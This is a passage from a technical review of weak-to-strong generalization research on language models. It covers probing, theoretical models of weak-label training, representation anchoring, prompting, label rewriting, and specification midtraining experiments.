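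The Waterbirds models were pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, so they may have been able to recognise birds before they saw the misleading data. A second experiment used networks without pretraining. Each image had a handwritten 0 or 1 in its top half and a harder picture, such as a coat or a dress, in its bottom half. The bottom half always determined the label. When the digit also matched the label on every training image, the networks relied on it completely and scored 0% on the worst group of test images. A linear classifier could still recover the coat or dress from their activations with high accuracy. When the harder pictures were cars and trucks, the classifier failed if the digit always matched the label in training, but succeeded if it matched on slightly fewer images, such as 99%.

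These experiments show that a model can represent a concept well even when its answers don't reflect it. They are less informative about erroneous labels, because every image had the correct label. When the bird and background conflicted, the label always matched the bird, so training rewarded the model for representing birds. A weak label, by contrast, always matches the supervisor's opinion, even when that opinion is wrong.

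Retraining the last layer also requires examples where the misleading cue fails. With weak labels, these would be questions that the supervisor gets wrong, together with the right answers. Developers may be able to collect some by paying experts to check a small sample. If even experts can't check the task, the precedent doesn't show how to complete the second stage.

### A theory of how weak labels find a direction

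Awano and Suzuki describe mathematically how weak labels could make a concept more prominent. They represent a prompt and its reply as a vector *x* with *d* coordinates. The true reward is a sum of separate parts, one for each task:

r(x) = r₁(θ₁·x) + r₂(θ₂·x) + … + r_K(θ_K·x)

Each θ is a direction, and θ·x measures how far the input x extends along it. For example, one task might be harmlessness, and its reward would depend only on how far the input extends along the harmlessness direction.

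The strong model has one hidden layer, with a separate group of neurons for each task. The target neurons initially point in random directions within the *s*-dimensional subspace that pretraining has identified. The supervisor is a smaller network that specialises in the target task and is already closely aligned with that task's direction.

At each step, the strong model draws an input, and the supervisor scores it. The algorithm limits the score to a narrow range, multiplies it by its own exponential, and uses the result to adjust the direction of each neuron.

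Let *z* be the alignment between a neuron and the target direction, with 1 meaning that they point the same way. A random direction in *s* dimensions typically has an alignment of about 1/√s, which is 0.09 when *s* is 128. Early in training, each step multiplies the alignment by roughly the same amount:

new z ≈ (1 + cη) × old z

Here η is the step size and *c* is a positive constant for neurons that start out suitably. The growth compounds, so going from 1/√s to nearly 1 takes about ln(s)/(2cη) steps. The proof requires a step size no larger than about 1/s^1.5, which is why the number of weak labels needed grows as s^1.5. For *s* = 128, s^1.5 is about 1,450.

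The exponential transformation matters because neurons start with such low alignment. Without it, the push toward the target would be proportional to a higher power of *z*. For the fourth-degree reward that Awano and Suzuki simulated, the push would be proportional to z³, which is 128 times smaller than *z* at the start. The transformation has this benefit only if the reward is the same for θ·x and −θ·x.

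In this model, weak labels literally raise salience. At the start of training, the target direction is no more prominent among the relevant neurons than any other direction in the subspace, but by the end a fixed share of those neurons point along it. In a simulation with 1,024 input coordinates and a 128-dimensional subspace, suitably initialised neurons reached an alignment of about 0.95 within 10,000 steps.

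But the theorem also assumes some salience, because the target neurons and nearly all the training inputs must already lie in the right subspace. The share of inputs outside that subspace must shrink faster than 1/√s as its dimension, *s*, grows. As a rough guide, 1/√s is 9% for 128 dimensions and 1% for 10,000. Awano and Suzuki suggest that generative fine-tuning may help by concentrating the model's inputs on the task. If so, their theory describes what weak labels can do after another process has already focused the model on the right kind of feature.

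The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the student aligns with the target direction more closely than the supervisor does, which matters for weak-to-strong training. The supervisor's errors and the share of inputs from other tasks limit the alignment that the theorem can guarantee. When Awano and Suzuki say that the student surpasses its supervisor, they mean that it learns the target direction while keeping directions for other tasks, which the specialised supervisor never had. The theorem explains how a supervisor can pass on a concept it already represents almost perfectly, but not how a student could recover a performance gap on the target task itself.

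The simulation's comparison with training on correct labels shows the value of concentrated inputs and a suitable algorithm, but gives no reason to prefer weak labels to correct ones. The target neurons trained on correct labels had not converged after 20 million steps. However, that training drew its inputs from all 1,024 dimensions and used no exponential transformation.

### How much pretraining has to supply

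*On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* gives pretraining a larger role. In its theory, the true labels depend on one direction in the data. It models pretraining as principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the data vary most. If that direction is close enough to the true one, training on weak labels can move the student's direction even closer to it.

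In this theory, a student that starts from a random direction fails even with correct labels, because the number of examples grows only in proportion to *d*. Its initial alignment with the true direction is around 1/√d, and random variation between examples overwhelms this weak signal. The student needs to start within a fixed angle of the true direction. For three common nonlinear functions, the proof guarantees success only within 0.6 to 6.1 degrees, depending on the function, although simulations succeeded from up to about 50 degrees away.

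By comparison, an alignment of 0.09 in Awano and Suzuki's simulation corresponds to an angle of about 85 degrees, so their student starts almost perpendicular to its target. In their theory, pretraining finds a subspace and weak labels find the direction within it, whereas in the other theory, pretraining comes close to the direction and weak labels make the final correction. The theories differ partly because of their assumptions about inputs, since Awano and Suzuki keep almost all of their inputs inside the relevant subspace.

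The theory in *On the Blessing of Pre-training* also includes a lasting cost from the supervisor's bias. Its upper bound on the student's squared distance from the truth moves from a starting value toward a floor:

floor = 7δG/μ + 2φ²/μ²

The first term comes from random variation in the training steps, the size of which is *G*, and it shrinks with the step size δ. The second depends on the supervisor's bias, φ, and the strength of the pull toward the truth, μ, and smaller steps can't remove it. In simulations, well-initialised students soon became more accurate than their supervisor and then levelled off, but with many more steps they drifted slowly back toward the supervisor's level of error. If weak labels are to serve as preparation, developers need to stop training on them before this drift begins.

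The paper's tests on language models fit the idea that salience before weak-label training matters. Students based on roughly the first 15 of the 154 Pythia-6.9B checkpoints failed to beat their supervisor, while students based on later checkpoints succeeded. On a harmlessness dataset, the accuracy of a linear probe on each checkpoint accounted for about 90% of the variation in the student's later accuracy. Probe accuracy predicted the student's accuracy better than the checkpoint's pretraining loss did.

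That correlation is less surprising given that the reported student accuracies come from a linear layer on top of a frozen checkpoint. The probe and the student were both linear classifiers on the same activations and differed mainly in their labels. The experiment supports the importance of pretraining, but it can't test whether weak labels raise salience, because the labels couldn't change the frozen model's representations.

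*Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* also explains weak-to-strong success with fixed representations. It identifies what the strong model can learn from its representations that the weak model can't learn from its own, and uses this to work out which errors in the weak labels the strong model can correct. A measure based on the theory predicted trends in weak-to-strong performance for 52 language models on five language tasks, without using any labels. The strong model can therefore outperform the weak one without any increase in salience during training, so good performance alone is poor evidence that salience increased.

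### When weak labels pull a model toward their source

Training on weak labels may also damage useful representations. A dataset has its own topics, writing style and labelling rules, so a model can fit its labels by relying on features that matter only in that dataset. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested this with reward models in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*. They trained each supervisor and student on one dataset of human or AI preferences, then evaluated them on others meant to measure the same broad quality, either helpfulness or harmlessness.

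To reduce the damage, they introduced *Representation Anchoring*. During training, they keep a frozen copy of the strong model as it was before it saw any weak labels. They give the student and the copy the same replies and penalise differences between their final-layer activations:

loss = weak-label loss + λ × (drift on reply 1 + drift on reply 2)

Drift is the squared difference between the two models' activations, averaged over the activation's dimensions and the tokens in the reply. The number λ controls the strength of the penalty and is 0.0001 in the main experiments. After training, developers discard the frozen copy. In a representative run, the method increased training time by about 14%.

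One set of experiments used a Llama model with 1 billion parameters to supervise one with 8 billion. The training data came from HelpSteer3, a collection of human judgements about helpfulness. The table shows how often, in per cent, each model chose the preferred reply. The strong ceiling is the larger model trained on correct HelpSteer3 labels.

| Test dataset | Weak supervisor | Ordinary student | Anchored student | Strong ceiling |
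|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.0 | 75.7 | 77.6 | 79.3 |
| Anthropic Helpful | 53.0 | 54.4 | 61.2 | 61.0 |
| UltraFeedback | 63.9 | 68.7 | 71.8 | 73.5 |

Anchoring raised PGR from 0.32 to 0.67 on HelpSteer3. On the unfamiliar datasets, it raised PGR from 0.18 to 1.02 for Anthropic Helpful and from 0.50 to 0.83 for UltraFeedback.

Le and colleagues also froze the trained students and fitted linear probes with correct HelpSteer3 labels. Probe accuracy on HelpSteer3 was 71.1% for the ordinary student and 75.2% for the anchored one. It was 55.1% and 60.0% on Anthropic Helpful, and 69.3% and 70.3% on UltraFeedback. Ordinary training on weak labels therefore left preferences harder to decode than anchored training did.

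This is evidence against relying on weak labels alone to raise salience, but it doesn't directly contradict the rise from 72% to 78% that Burns and colleagues found. Le and colleagues compared two students after training but did not probe the model before it saw weak labels. Ordinary training may have made preferences harder to decode than they were at the start, or easier but by less than anchored training did. The probes also missed information that the students were using. The ordinary student was 75.7% accurate on HelpSteer3 with its own output layer, but a probe with correct labels reached only 71.1%.

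Most of the loss on unfamiliar data came from training on one dataset and testing on another, and only a small part came from weak labels. Across all pairs of datasets, ordinary students scored 6.37 points below models trained on correct labels from the dataset used for testing. Students trained on correct labels from the other dataset still scored 5.22 points below those models. Weak labels accounted for the remaining 1.15 points, which anchoring reduced to 0.23.

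The datasets differed in several ways. Preferred replies averaged 389 tokens in HelpSteer3 and 56 in Anthropic Helpful, and the human or model labellers followed different rules. Le and colleagues acknowledge that they can't identify drift in the representations as the sole cause of poor transfer.

Anchoring didn't always help. When the Llama student trained on Anthropic Helpful, anchoring lowered its accuracy on HelpSteer3 from 68.9% to 66.3%. With Qwen models trained on HelpSteer3, the anchored student scored 56.8% on Anthropic Helpful, below its supervisor's 59.4%. The Qwen model trained on correct HelpSteer3 labels scored 58.4%, also below the supervisor, so weak labels can't fully explain that failure.

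A related problem arises when the supervisor has to label unfamiliar data. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) tested image models in this situation, using 19 kinds of image corruption. For 11 of them, the student did worse than its supervisor. These results measure accuracy, so they don't show whether the student's representations had deteriorated or only its output layer had learned the wrong rule.

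Keeping a model close to its pretrained state has not always helped. Burns and colleagues found no significant improvement from stronger weight decay, dropout, or updating only a small number of parameters. Training a linear probe before fine-tuning the whole model, which is meant to protect pretrained representations, did not help either. Burns and colleagues describe their tests as preliminary and note that such methods may matter more when the student can easily imitate its supervisor's errors.

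The form of the restriction may matter too. Le and colleagues compared anchoring with a penalty on changes to the model's weights, using the Llama students trained on HelpSteer3. The weight penalty gave a larger gain over the supervisor than anchoring did on UltraFeedback (9.0 points against 7.9), but a much smaller one on Anthropic Helpful (4.2 against 8.2). Stopping training early, based on performance on HelpSteer3, gave smaller gains than anchoring on all three datasets.

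Very strong anchoring also did worse than weak anchoring. Raising λ by a factor of 100 lowered accuracy from 77.6% to 76.6% on HelpSteer3 and from 61.2% to 58.2% on Anthropic Helpful, although both scores stayed above the ordinary student's. Some change in the representations was evidently useful, as we would expect if weak labels can raise the salience of the intended concept. The weakest of the three penalties tested worked best, so an even weaker one might work better.

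A direct test would probe the same model before it sees weak labels, after ordinary training, and after anchored training. It would use familiar and unfamiliar data and report the probe's accuracy separately on examples the supervisor mislabelled. If anchoring made the probe more accurate on those examples than it was on the original model, developers would have a better first stage for the linearise-then-probe method. They would still need a way to choose the probe without a full set of correct labels.

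## The case for prompts and in-context examples

Training on weak labels can damage the representations it is meant to draw on. A prompt avoids this because it changes the model's input, not its weights. If the model already learned the intended concept in pretraining, a few words may be enough to make the model use it. A developer can ask directly whether a statement is true, or show the model a handful of labelled statements from which it can infer the rule. The second method is called *in-context learning*, or few-shot prompting.

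Pretraining gives a model a lot of practice at working out from the opening of a document what kind of document it is, which it has to do to predict the rest. If a page begins with five film reviews, each followed by a one-word verdict, it will probably continue that way, and a model that recognises the pattern will predict the sixth verdict better. A few examples may be enough because the model only has to choose among concepts it already has, and so few examples give it little opportunity to learn the supervisor's mistakes.

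Developers can use a prompt instead of training, keep it in the input while they fine-tune on weak labels, or use it to make the strong model rewrite the weak labels before training.

### Prompts in place of training

Burns and colleagues compared prompting with fine-tuning on seven of their language tasks. With correct labels, five-example prompts worked poorly for most model sizes but rivalled fine-tuning on many tasks for the largest models. When the prompts used the weak supervisor's labels instead, accuracy was lower and improved with better supervisors, as it does in fine-tuning. Smaller students did poorly with these prompts, but the largest did about as well as students fine-tuned on weak labels, and sometimes better.

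Five weak labels contain very little information. If the supervisor is right 70% of the time, all five will be correct in only about 17% of prompts. The largest students could still match fine-tuning, which suggests that they needed little help to find the right concept.

Prompting still generally did worse than fine-tuning with the *confidence loss*, an added term that rewards confident predictions even when they contradict the weak labels. A large set of weak labels is therefore more useful than five examples if the training method lets the student's predictions contradict some of those labels.

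The comparison may also make prompting look better than it is, because the models had probably seen similar tasks in pretraining. Burns and colleagues conjecture that fine-tuning benefits less from this exposure. In a separate experiment, they used AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, to supervise vision models that had learned from images without any labels. These models could not be prompted, but linear probes trained on their activations with AlexNet's labels were considerably more accurate than AlexNet.

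A few faulty labels in a prompt might do little harm, partly because models make little use of them. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu et al., 2022) found that replacing the labels in prompts with random ones barely reduced accuracy. The examples still showed the model what kind of text to expect, which labels were available and how to format an answer. The model apparently recognised the task from these clues and relied on pretraining for the rule that connects texts to labels.

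However, random labels are an easier test than weak ones because they don't favour any competing concept. A weak supervisor's mistakes follow a pattern that a capable model might recognise. Larger models may also take more notice of labels. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (Si, Friedman and colleagues, 2023) cites later work in which models learned from flipped labels in a prompt, an ability that emerged with scale. The models Burns and colleagues tested can't have ignored the labels either, since weak labels lowered their accuracy.

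If a model ignores the labels, it can't learn from them which concept the developers intend. It will use whichever concept is most natural to it for the task, which may not be the intended one.

### Choosing between concepts that fit the same examples

Si and colleagues measured which features models tend to use by writing prompts with 16 labelled examples in which two features predicted the label equally well. In one prompt, every text labelled 1 was a positive film review and every text labelled 0 was a negative restaurant review, so the labels could stand for sentiment or topic. They tested the model on 1,200 texts where the two features predicted different labels, such as positive restaurant reviews. They measured the model's preference for a feature as the share of answers that matched it, with 50% meaning no preference.

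One study tested two versions of GPT-3 in January 2023. One had only ordinary pretraining, and the other, text-davinci-002, had further training to follow instructions. Both used a review's sentiment much more than alternatives such as its length or final punctuation mark. On tasks involving pairs of texts, the pretrained model tended to use shallow features, such as whether the two texts shared words. The instruction-tuned model tended to use the features the datasets were designed to test, such as whether one sentence implies another. On a dataset of toxic comments, where the alternatives included the religion or race a comment mentioned, neither model clearly used one feature more than another.

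These preferences are a form of salience, since the labels gave no reason to choose one feature over the other. To change them, Si and colleagues tried four modifications of the prompt:

- replacing the labels 0 and 1 with meaningful words, such as "short" and "long"
- adding an instruction that described the intended feature
- adding a stock explanation to each example, such as that the review ends with an exclamation mark
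- replacing half the examples with ones that fitted only the intended feature

Instructions hardly changed the pretrained model's behavior, raising its use of the dataset's usual feature by 1.6 percentage points on average and lowering its use of the alternatives by 2.4. Meaningful label words and explanations shifted its feature use by 12 to 16 points in either direction. In the instruction-tuned model, instructions raised the use of alternative features by 24.2 points, label words by 24.4 and explanations by 33.8. Examples that ruled out the usual feature raised the use of alternatives by only 21.1 points, from 30.5% to 51.6%, even though half of them contradicted the model's preferred feature.

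The averages hide large differences between features. The table shows the percentage of the instruction-tuned model's answers that followed the alternative feature when Si and colleagues tried to make the model use it. The inputs were pairs of sentences, and the usual task is to decide whether the first implies the second.

| Intended feature | No change | Label words | Instruction | Explanations | Clarifying examples |
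|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government text or fiction | 28.7 | 95.5 | 70.7 | 76.4 | 66.0 |
| Government text or telephone call | 39.5 | 97.7 | 80.8 | 91.3 | 85.4 |
| Second sentence contains a negation | 34.7 | 33.8 | 63.4 | 43.8 | 35.4 |
| Second sentence longer or shorter | 27.3 | 22.8 | 34.1 | 53.8 | 40.1 |
| Sentences share their words | 39.2 | 36.0 | 35.4 | 42.3 | 51.9 |

Naming the genre made the model sort by genre almost perfectly and worked much better than examples that ruled out the usual task. The same kind of hint didn't help the model sort by length or shared words. Si and colleagues conclude that features unrelated to meaning are hard to select by any of these methods. Strong preferences were also hard to override. The instruction-tuned model kept sorting reviews by sentiment even when the instruction and the examples favoured punctuation.

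This is encouraging for concepts such as truth and answer quality, which have ordinary names and concern the meaning of a text. It is less encouraging when the competing concept also concerns meaning, as "what the supervisor would say" does, rather than a shallow feature like punctuation. Si and colleagues also used only correct labels, so their results cover ambiguity about the intended concept but not errors in the labels.

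Both of their models are several generations old, and current models probably follow instructions far better. But Wen and colleagues (2025) found that optimised prompts did little better than guessing, which is still a reason for doubt.

### Prompts that stay in place during training

A prompt can also be the starting point for fine-tuning. Without one, developers usually add a new output layer to a pretrained model, and that layer has to learn from the labels what each output means. With a prompt, they turn the task into text with a gap, such as a review followed by "The film was", and train the model to fill the gap with "great" or "terrible". From the first fine-tuning step, the model can use what it learned about those words in pretraining.

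Le Scao and Rush (2021) measured this advantage in *How Many Data Points is a Prompt Worth?* They fine-tuned models with and without a prompt on increasing amounts of labelled data, then counted how many more labelled examples the models without a prompt needed to reach the same accuracy. On average across classification tasks, the difference was hundreds of examples.

That is a direct gain in salience if we measure salience by how few examples a model needs. But the prompt both points to a concept and removes the need to learn a new output format. As with generative fine-tuning, the second effect could account for some of the gain without making the intended concept any more prominent relative to its competitors. A control could keep the sentence with the gap but use unrelated words as the labels, which would preserve the format and remove the hint about the concept.

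Le Scao and Rush used correct labels. With weak labels, needing several hundred fewer examples could have an added benefit, because developers could stop training before the student had much chance to learn the supervisor's mistakes. If they train for longer, the labels may undo the prompt's initial advantage, much as the intended feature's larger scale stopped mattering in the two-feature example. Developers can also do the opposite and prompt for the unwanted trait during training, which is closer to steering.

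### Rewriting the weak labels before training

A prompt no longer conflicts with contrary labels if it is used to correct them. *A statistical framework for weak-to-strong generalization* (Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues, 2024) proposes that the strong model should infer the concept from the supervisor's answers, write better answers, and then train on those, so that it never has to imitate the supervisor's mistakes.

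Their theory treats a language model as a mixture of concepts:

P(answer | question) = Σₖ P(answer | question, concept k) × P(concept k | question)

A concept here might be a persona or a way of explaining things. The last factor is the weight the model gives to each concept, which corresponds closely to salience. The factor before it is how the model answers once it has adopted a concept, which reflects its ability. On this account, the strong model gives good answers but puts too little weight on the right concept. The aim is to transfer that concept from the weak supervisor, which has it but gives poor answers, without also transferring the supervisor's lack of ability.

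In the simplest version, answers are numbers and there are two concepts. The strong model's answers cluster tightly around one value for each concept, and the weak labels equal the intended concept's value plus a lot of random noise. Somerstep and colleagues treat fine-tuning as a compromise between matching the weak labels and staying close to the original model. A model that stays very close to the original keeps its old concept, while one that matches the labels closely copies their noise. They prove a lower bound on the error that reflects both problems, and conclude that ordinary fine-tuning is fundamentally limited.

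The conclusion is stronger than this version of the theory supports. Suppose the right answer is 10 under the intended concept and 0 under the model's usual one, which starts with 90% of the weight, and the noise in the weak labels has a standard deviation of 2. Copying the labels gives an average squared error of about 4, and no training gives about 90. But their formula for the fine-tuned model also allows settings in which a label shifts the weight to the nearer concept and the model then gives its own answer under that concept. If the model's own answers vary by only 0.1, one such setting has an error of about 0.8. Almost all of that error comes from the fewer than 1% of labels noisy enough to fall nearer the wrong concept's answer. Fine-tuning can work quite well in this theory, as it often did for Burns and colleagues, provided someone can find the right setting.

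A later version of the paper considers a supervisor with systematic errors. Each concept is now a linear rule, and the average result of fine-tuning is a blend:

fine-tuned rule = γ × supervisor's rule + (1 − γ) × strong model's original rule

The number γ ranges from 0 to 1 and is larger when the model moves further from its original state. The target rule does not lie on the line between the other two rules, so no value of γ produces it. This limit is more serious, but it comes from treating fine-tuning as an average of two rules. A real network may be able to select a concept instead of blending.

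In this theory, in-context learning does select among concepts. Each example in the prompt counts as evidence about which concept is intended, and the model uses Bayes' rule to update the weight it gives each one. It then answers with its full ability, because its parameters have not changed. Somerstep and colleagues prove that the error from choosing the wrong concept shrinks exponentially as the number of examples grows, and faster when the concepts imply very different answers or the labels contain less noise.

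#### Teaching a model to talk like a pirate

In their main experiment, Somerstep and colleagues wanted GPT-3.5-Turbo to answer like a pirate without becoming less accurate. As weak supervisors, they used two much smaller models, Falcon-7B-Instruct and Llama-2-7B-Chat, which they instructed to answer 100 questions as pirates. When asked who played Billy the Kid in the film *The Left Handed Gun*, Falcon answered in pirate style but named John Wayne instead of Paul Newman.

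To rewrite this answer, they gave GPT-3.5 five other questions with their weak answers, followed by the film question without Falcon's answer. GPT-3.5 picked up the style from the examples and named Paul Newman. They repeated this for every question, then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on the new answers. The fine-tuning and test prompts contained no examples and no mention of pirates, so the model could learn the persona only from the answers.

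The difference was clear on new questions. When asked for words that rhyme with "instruct", a model fine-tuned on Falcon's original answers promised in pirate language to come up with some but gave none. A model fine-tuned on the rewritten answers also talked like a pirate, but it offered "destruct" and "conduct".

Their second method, *infer-and-respond*, has the strong model state its guess about the concept. Developers show the model a batch of weak answers and ask it to describe their common style in one sentence. They put that sentence into a new prompt as an instruction, and the model answers each training question again. They then fine-tune the model on these answers, leaving the instruction out of the training prompts.

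GPT-4 graded the fine-tuned models' answers from 1 to 10 for content and for pirate style, and the researchers averaged 20 gradings of each. The test questions came from 100-question versions of TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), AlpacaEval (general requests) and MMLU (exam questions). The table gives the content score and then the style score, with Falcon as the supervisor.

| Training answers | TruthfulQA | AlpacaEval | MMLU |
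|---|---|---|---|
| None (original GPT-3.5) | 8.81 / 1.01 | 9.31 / 1.09 | 8.99 / 1.03 |
| Falcon's answers | 4.41 / 7.83 | 4.93 / 7.28 | 5.49 / 6.97 |
| Rewritten from five examples | 8.66 / 7.72 | 9.21 / 5.52 | 9.09 / 1.02 |
| Infer-and-respond | 8.29 / 9.67 | 9.28 / 9.44 | 8.14 / 7.46 |

Fine-tuning on Falcon's answers taught the pirate style but nearly halved the content scores. Rewriting from examples restored the content, but the style was weaker on AlpacaEval and disappeared on MMLU, whose questions differ most from the training questions. Infer-and-respond kept most of the content and, on every test, produced a stronger style than Falcon's own answers did.

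With Llama as the supervisor, the model lost the style on MMLU even when it was fine-tuned on Llama's original answers. It scored 1.05 for style, about the same as the original GPT-3.5, while rewriting from examples gave 1.03 and infer-and-respond gave 8.11.

In a second task, the strong model had to learn to explain scientific ideas through analogies, with Llama as the supervisor. Fine-tuning on Llama's answers lowered accuracy only from 9.93 to 9.42 and raised the analogy score from 0.30 to 9.28. Rewriting from examples restored accuracy to 9.92, but the analogy score was 2.36. Infer-and-respond scored 9.82 for accuracy and 9.86 for analogies.

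Somerstep and colleagues attribute this failure of rewriting from examples to a link between content and style. A poor understanding of a scientific idea leads to a poor analogy, whereas an answer about films can be right or wrong when written in pirate style. Five examples may also fail to establish that every answer should use an analogy. The strong model would then use analogies in only some of its new answers, and fine-tuning would pass on this inconsistency. Naming the concept in a sentence makes the model use it in every answer.

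Developers can also read the sentence. In the analogy task, one inferred description was "friendly and engaging, using relatable examples and metaphors to simplify complex concepts", which includes the intended concept but adds an unrequested friendly tone. A person could notice and delete that addition before the model wrote any training answers, which is much harder with a concept stored in a network's weights.

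But if a concept fits in a sentence, the developers could often have stated it themselves. In these experiments they already had, by telling the weak supervisors to be pirates or to use analogies. Infer-and-respond would be most useful when people can recognise or demonstrate a quality but can't describe it. Somerstep and colleagues did not compare their method with instructing GPT-3.5 to answer as a pirate and fine-tuning it on the results, which would show what the weak answers contribute. They also did not train a model on correct answers in the pirate style, so there is no strong ceiling from which to calculate PGR.

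#### When the mistakes concern the concept itself

The pirate answers were wrong about films and animals, but they were nearly always right about how pirates talk. In most weak-to-strong training experiments, the weak labels are instead wrong about the intended concept itself. If that concept is truth, every factual mistake is evidence for some other concept. Somerstep and colleagues acknowledged in the first version of their paper that their framework did not cover objective tasks.

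For supervisors with systematic errors, the proof in the later analysis requires the weak answers to be closer, on average, to what the intended concept implies than to what any competing concept implies. Pirate answers with factual mistakes meet this condition because they look more like pirate answers than like a standard assistant's answers. But the condition fails if one of the competing concepts is "what this supervisor would say", because that concept fits the weak answers perfectly. Somerstep and colleagues exclude a similar case by assumption in another of their proofs and call it obviously problematic.

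Suppose, for illustration, that a model is choosing between two explanations of the labels in its prompt. If the labels follow the truth, each is correct with a probability of 90%. If they follow the supervisor's opinion, each matches that opinion with a probability of 99%. By Bayes' rule, a correct label that matches the supervisor's opinion multiplies the odds in favour of truth by 0.90/0.99, or about 0.91. A mistaken label that matches it multiplies them by 0.10/0.99, or about 0.10.

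With five examples, one of them mistaken, the odds in favour of truth shrink to about 7% of their starting value. The model will still choose truth if those odds started above about 14.5 to 1. With 20 examples, four of them mistaken, the odds would have to start above about 44,000 to 1. More examples help when no competing concept fits them better than the intended one, as in the pirate experiment. When one does, a short prompt is safer, for the same reason that short training was safer in the two-feature example.

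The calculation assumes that the model can predict the supervisor's opinion very well. The large students in the experiments by Burns and colleagues probably couldn't, which may be part of why five weak labels worked so well for them. A human supervisor's mistakes would be easier to predict.

Somerstep and colleagues ran into a version of this problem when they tried to teach models to write about women in male-dominated jobs. They had a language model insert factual errors into 52 biographies of famous women. One corrupted biography described the astronomer Vera Rubin as a botanist with a Nobel Prize in Literature. The intended concept was better representation of women, but when they asked the strong model to infer the values behind the biographies, the errors about women's achievements led it to pick up what they call toxic values.

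They therefore dropped the inference step and asked the strong model to improve each biography, a method they call *ask-to-improve*. GPT-4o graded accuracy out of 10, and representation is the share of new stories about women.

| Training biographies | GPT-3.5-Turbo | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 8.97 / 0.71 | 8.76 / 0.92 |
| Corrupted | 7.80 / 1.00 | 6.81 / 1.00 |
| Improved by the model | 9.03 / 0.96 | 8.77 / 0.98 |

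Training on the improved biographies restored accuracy and kept nearly all of the gain in representation. But the accuracy test covered the same 52 women as the training data, so it partly measures how well the models had corrected those biographies rather than how accurately they would write about anyone else. GPT-4o-mini also had little room to improve on representation, since 92% of its stories were already about women before training.

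The strong model also did not always correct the errors. The corrupted biography of Judith Love Cohen, an aerospace engineer who helped create a guidance system for the Apollo lunar module, described her as a marine biologist whose work saved the crew of a stranded Arctic ship. The improved version restored her profession but kept the ship. Without a statement of the intended concept, the strong model had to rely on its own judgement about which parts of the weak answer were correct.

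## The case for documents that state the intended concept

When the strong model improved the faulty biographies, it had to guess which parts to keep, because nobody had told it what the biographies should teach. Before the model sees any labels, developers can instead write down the intended concept and their reasons for it, turn this into a large collection of documents, and train the model to predict the text. This stage comes between general pretraining and fine-tuning, and researchers call it *midtraining*.

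The argument for stating the intended concept in a document is that examples alone rarely settle what a model should learn from them. Suppose a company fine-tunes a model on conversations in which an assistant declines to give out customers' addresses. The model might learn to protect privacy, or it might learn to refuse any request containing the word "address". A page explaining that the company wants to protect its customers' privacy fits only the first lesson, whereas more conversations of the same kind would fit both.

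A pretrained model already has a concept of privacy but lacks a link between that concept and its task, much as the model in the poetry experiment lacked a link between the sun and which poem was better. Documents can create that link before fine-tuning, so that the intended concept is the most salient explanation of the demonstrations. Generative fine-tuning can't do this directly, because ordinary task text doesn't name the concept. A prompt can name it, but usually in only a few sentences, whereas a set of documents can apply it to thousands of situations.

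### From a specification to a training set

*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) starts with a written specification of how a model should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec or Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. A language model writes varied documents that discuss the specification, and the developers train the student on them. They then fine-tune the student on demonstrations, conversations where the assistant behaves as the specification requires. The documents should teach the student what the developers want and why, and the demonstrations should teach it to act accordingly.

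*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual way to generate the documents. Developers break the specification into separate facts or values, then have a model write many documents that each support a few of them. The documents vary in type, scenario and framing.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) includes the prompts for a version of this process at Anthropic. Claude first lists about a hundred types of document, including blog posts and podcast transcripts. It divides these into several thousand subtypes, such as a French podcast known for scepticism about AI progress. It then drafts documents for each subtype, using the constitution as a reference, and a fresh copy of Claude rewrites every draft. The instructions ask for some documents that criticise the constitution or take no side, so that the collection resembles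 real writing. But any quotation from Claude must agree with the constitution, because a model could learn to imitate a bad example.

The documents are plain text, not conversations. To test whether this matters, Kutasov and colleagues converted each set of documents into chats in which a user asks about the assistant's values and the assistant answers with the document's content. Models trained on the original documents recalled the constitution better and made up less about it, though the difference was smaller on open-ended questions. Kutasov and colleagues believe that models get used to absorbing facts from documents during pretraining, while chat data mostly teaches them how to use what they know. A model trained to recite unfamiliar facts in a chat may even learn that assistants make things up.

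### The cheese experiment

Li and colleagues demonstrate the idea with deliberately trivial preferences. Suppose developers want a model to favour affordable things, but their only demonstrations are conversations in which an assistant prefers some cheeses to others, such as cream cheese to Brie. These preferences are consistent with valuing affordability, but also with liking American culture or with no wider value at all.

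The researchers wrote two specifications for the same cheese preferences, explaining them by affordability in one and by American culture in the other. They trained two copies of the base model Llama 3.1-8B, each on documents about one specification, and then fine-tuned both on the same cheese conversations.

On subjects other than cheese, the affordability model preferred cheaper items in areas such as art, transport and fashion, while the other model endorsed more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Each had generalised to the value in its own documents, and the result held on average over four training runs. Both models were trained on documents about cheese and on the same demonstrations, so extra training or familiarity with the topic can't explain the difference.

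Li and colleagues also trained models on the documents and on general instruction data, but not on the cheese conversations. These models showed the intended values less strongly than the models that received both stages. The cheese conversations therefore strengthened these values, even though they expressed no preference about art or politics. We would expect this if the documents make a concept more salient and the demonstrations then select it.

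Baines and colleagues repeated the experiment on six models, as closely as they could without all of the original data and scoring code. They wanted to know whether the two stages do more in combination than they would separately. For either value, this calculation gives the answer:

interaction = (both stages − cheese data only) − (documents only − neither)

Suppose a model chooses the affordable item 50% of the time with neither the documents nor the cheese data, 60% with the documents only, 52% with the cheese data only and 70% with both. The documents add 18 points when the cheese data follows and 10 points when it doesn't, so the interaction is 8 points. If the documents simply made the model choose affordable items more often, by the same amount whatever training came next, the interaction would be zero.

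The table shows the interaction in each model, with 95% confidence intervals. If the underlying scores are rates, an interaction of 0.10 is ten percentage points.

| Model | Affordability | American culture |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | −0.040 (−0.083 to 0.003) | 0.160 (0.110 to 0.210) |
| Gemma | 0.115 (0.069 to 0.162) | 0.043 (0.004 to 0.081) |
| OLMo | −0.008 (−0.056 to 0.039) | 0.092 (0.049 to 0.136) |
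| Qwen | −0.025 (−0.068 to 0.018) | 0.020 (−0.029 to 0.069) |
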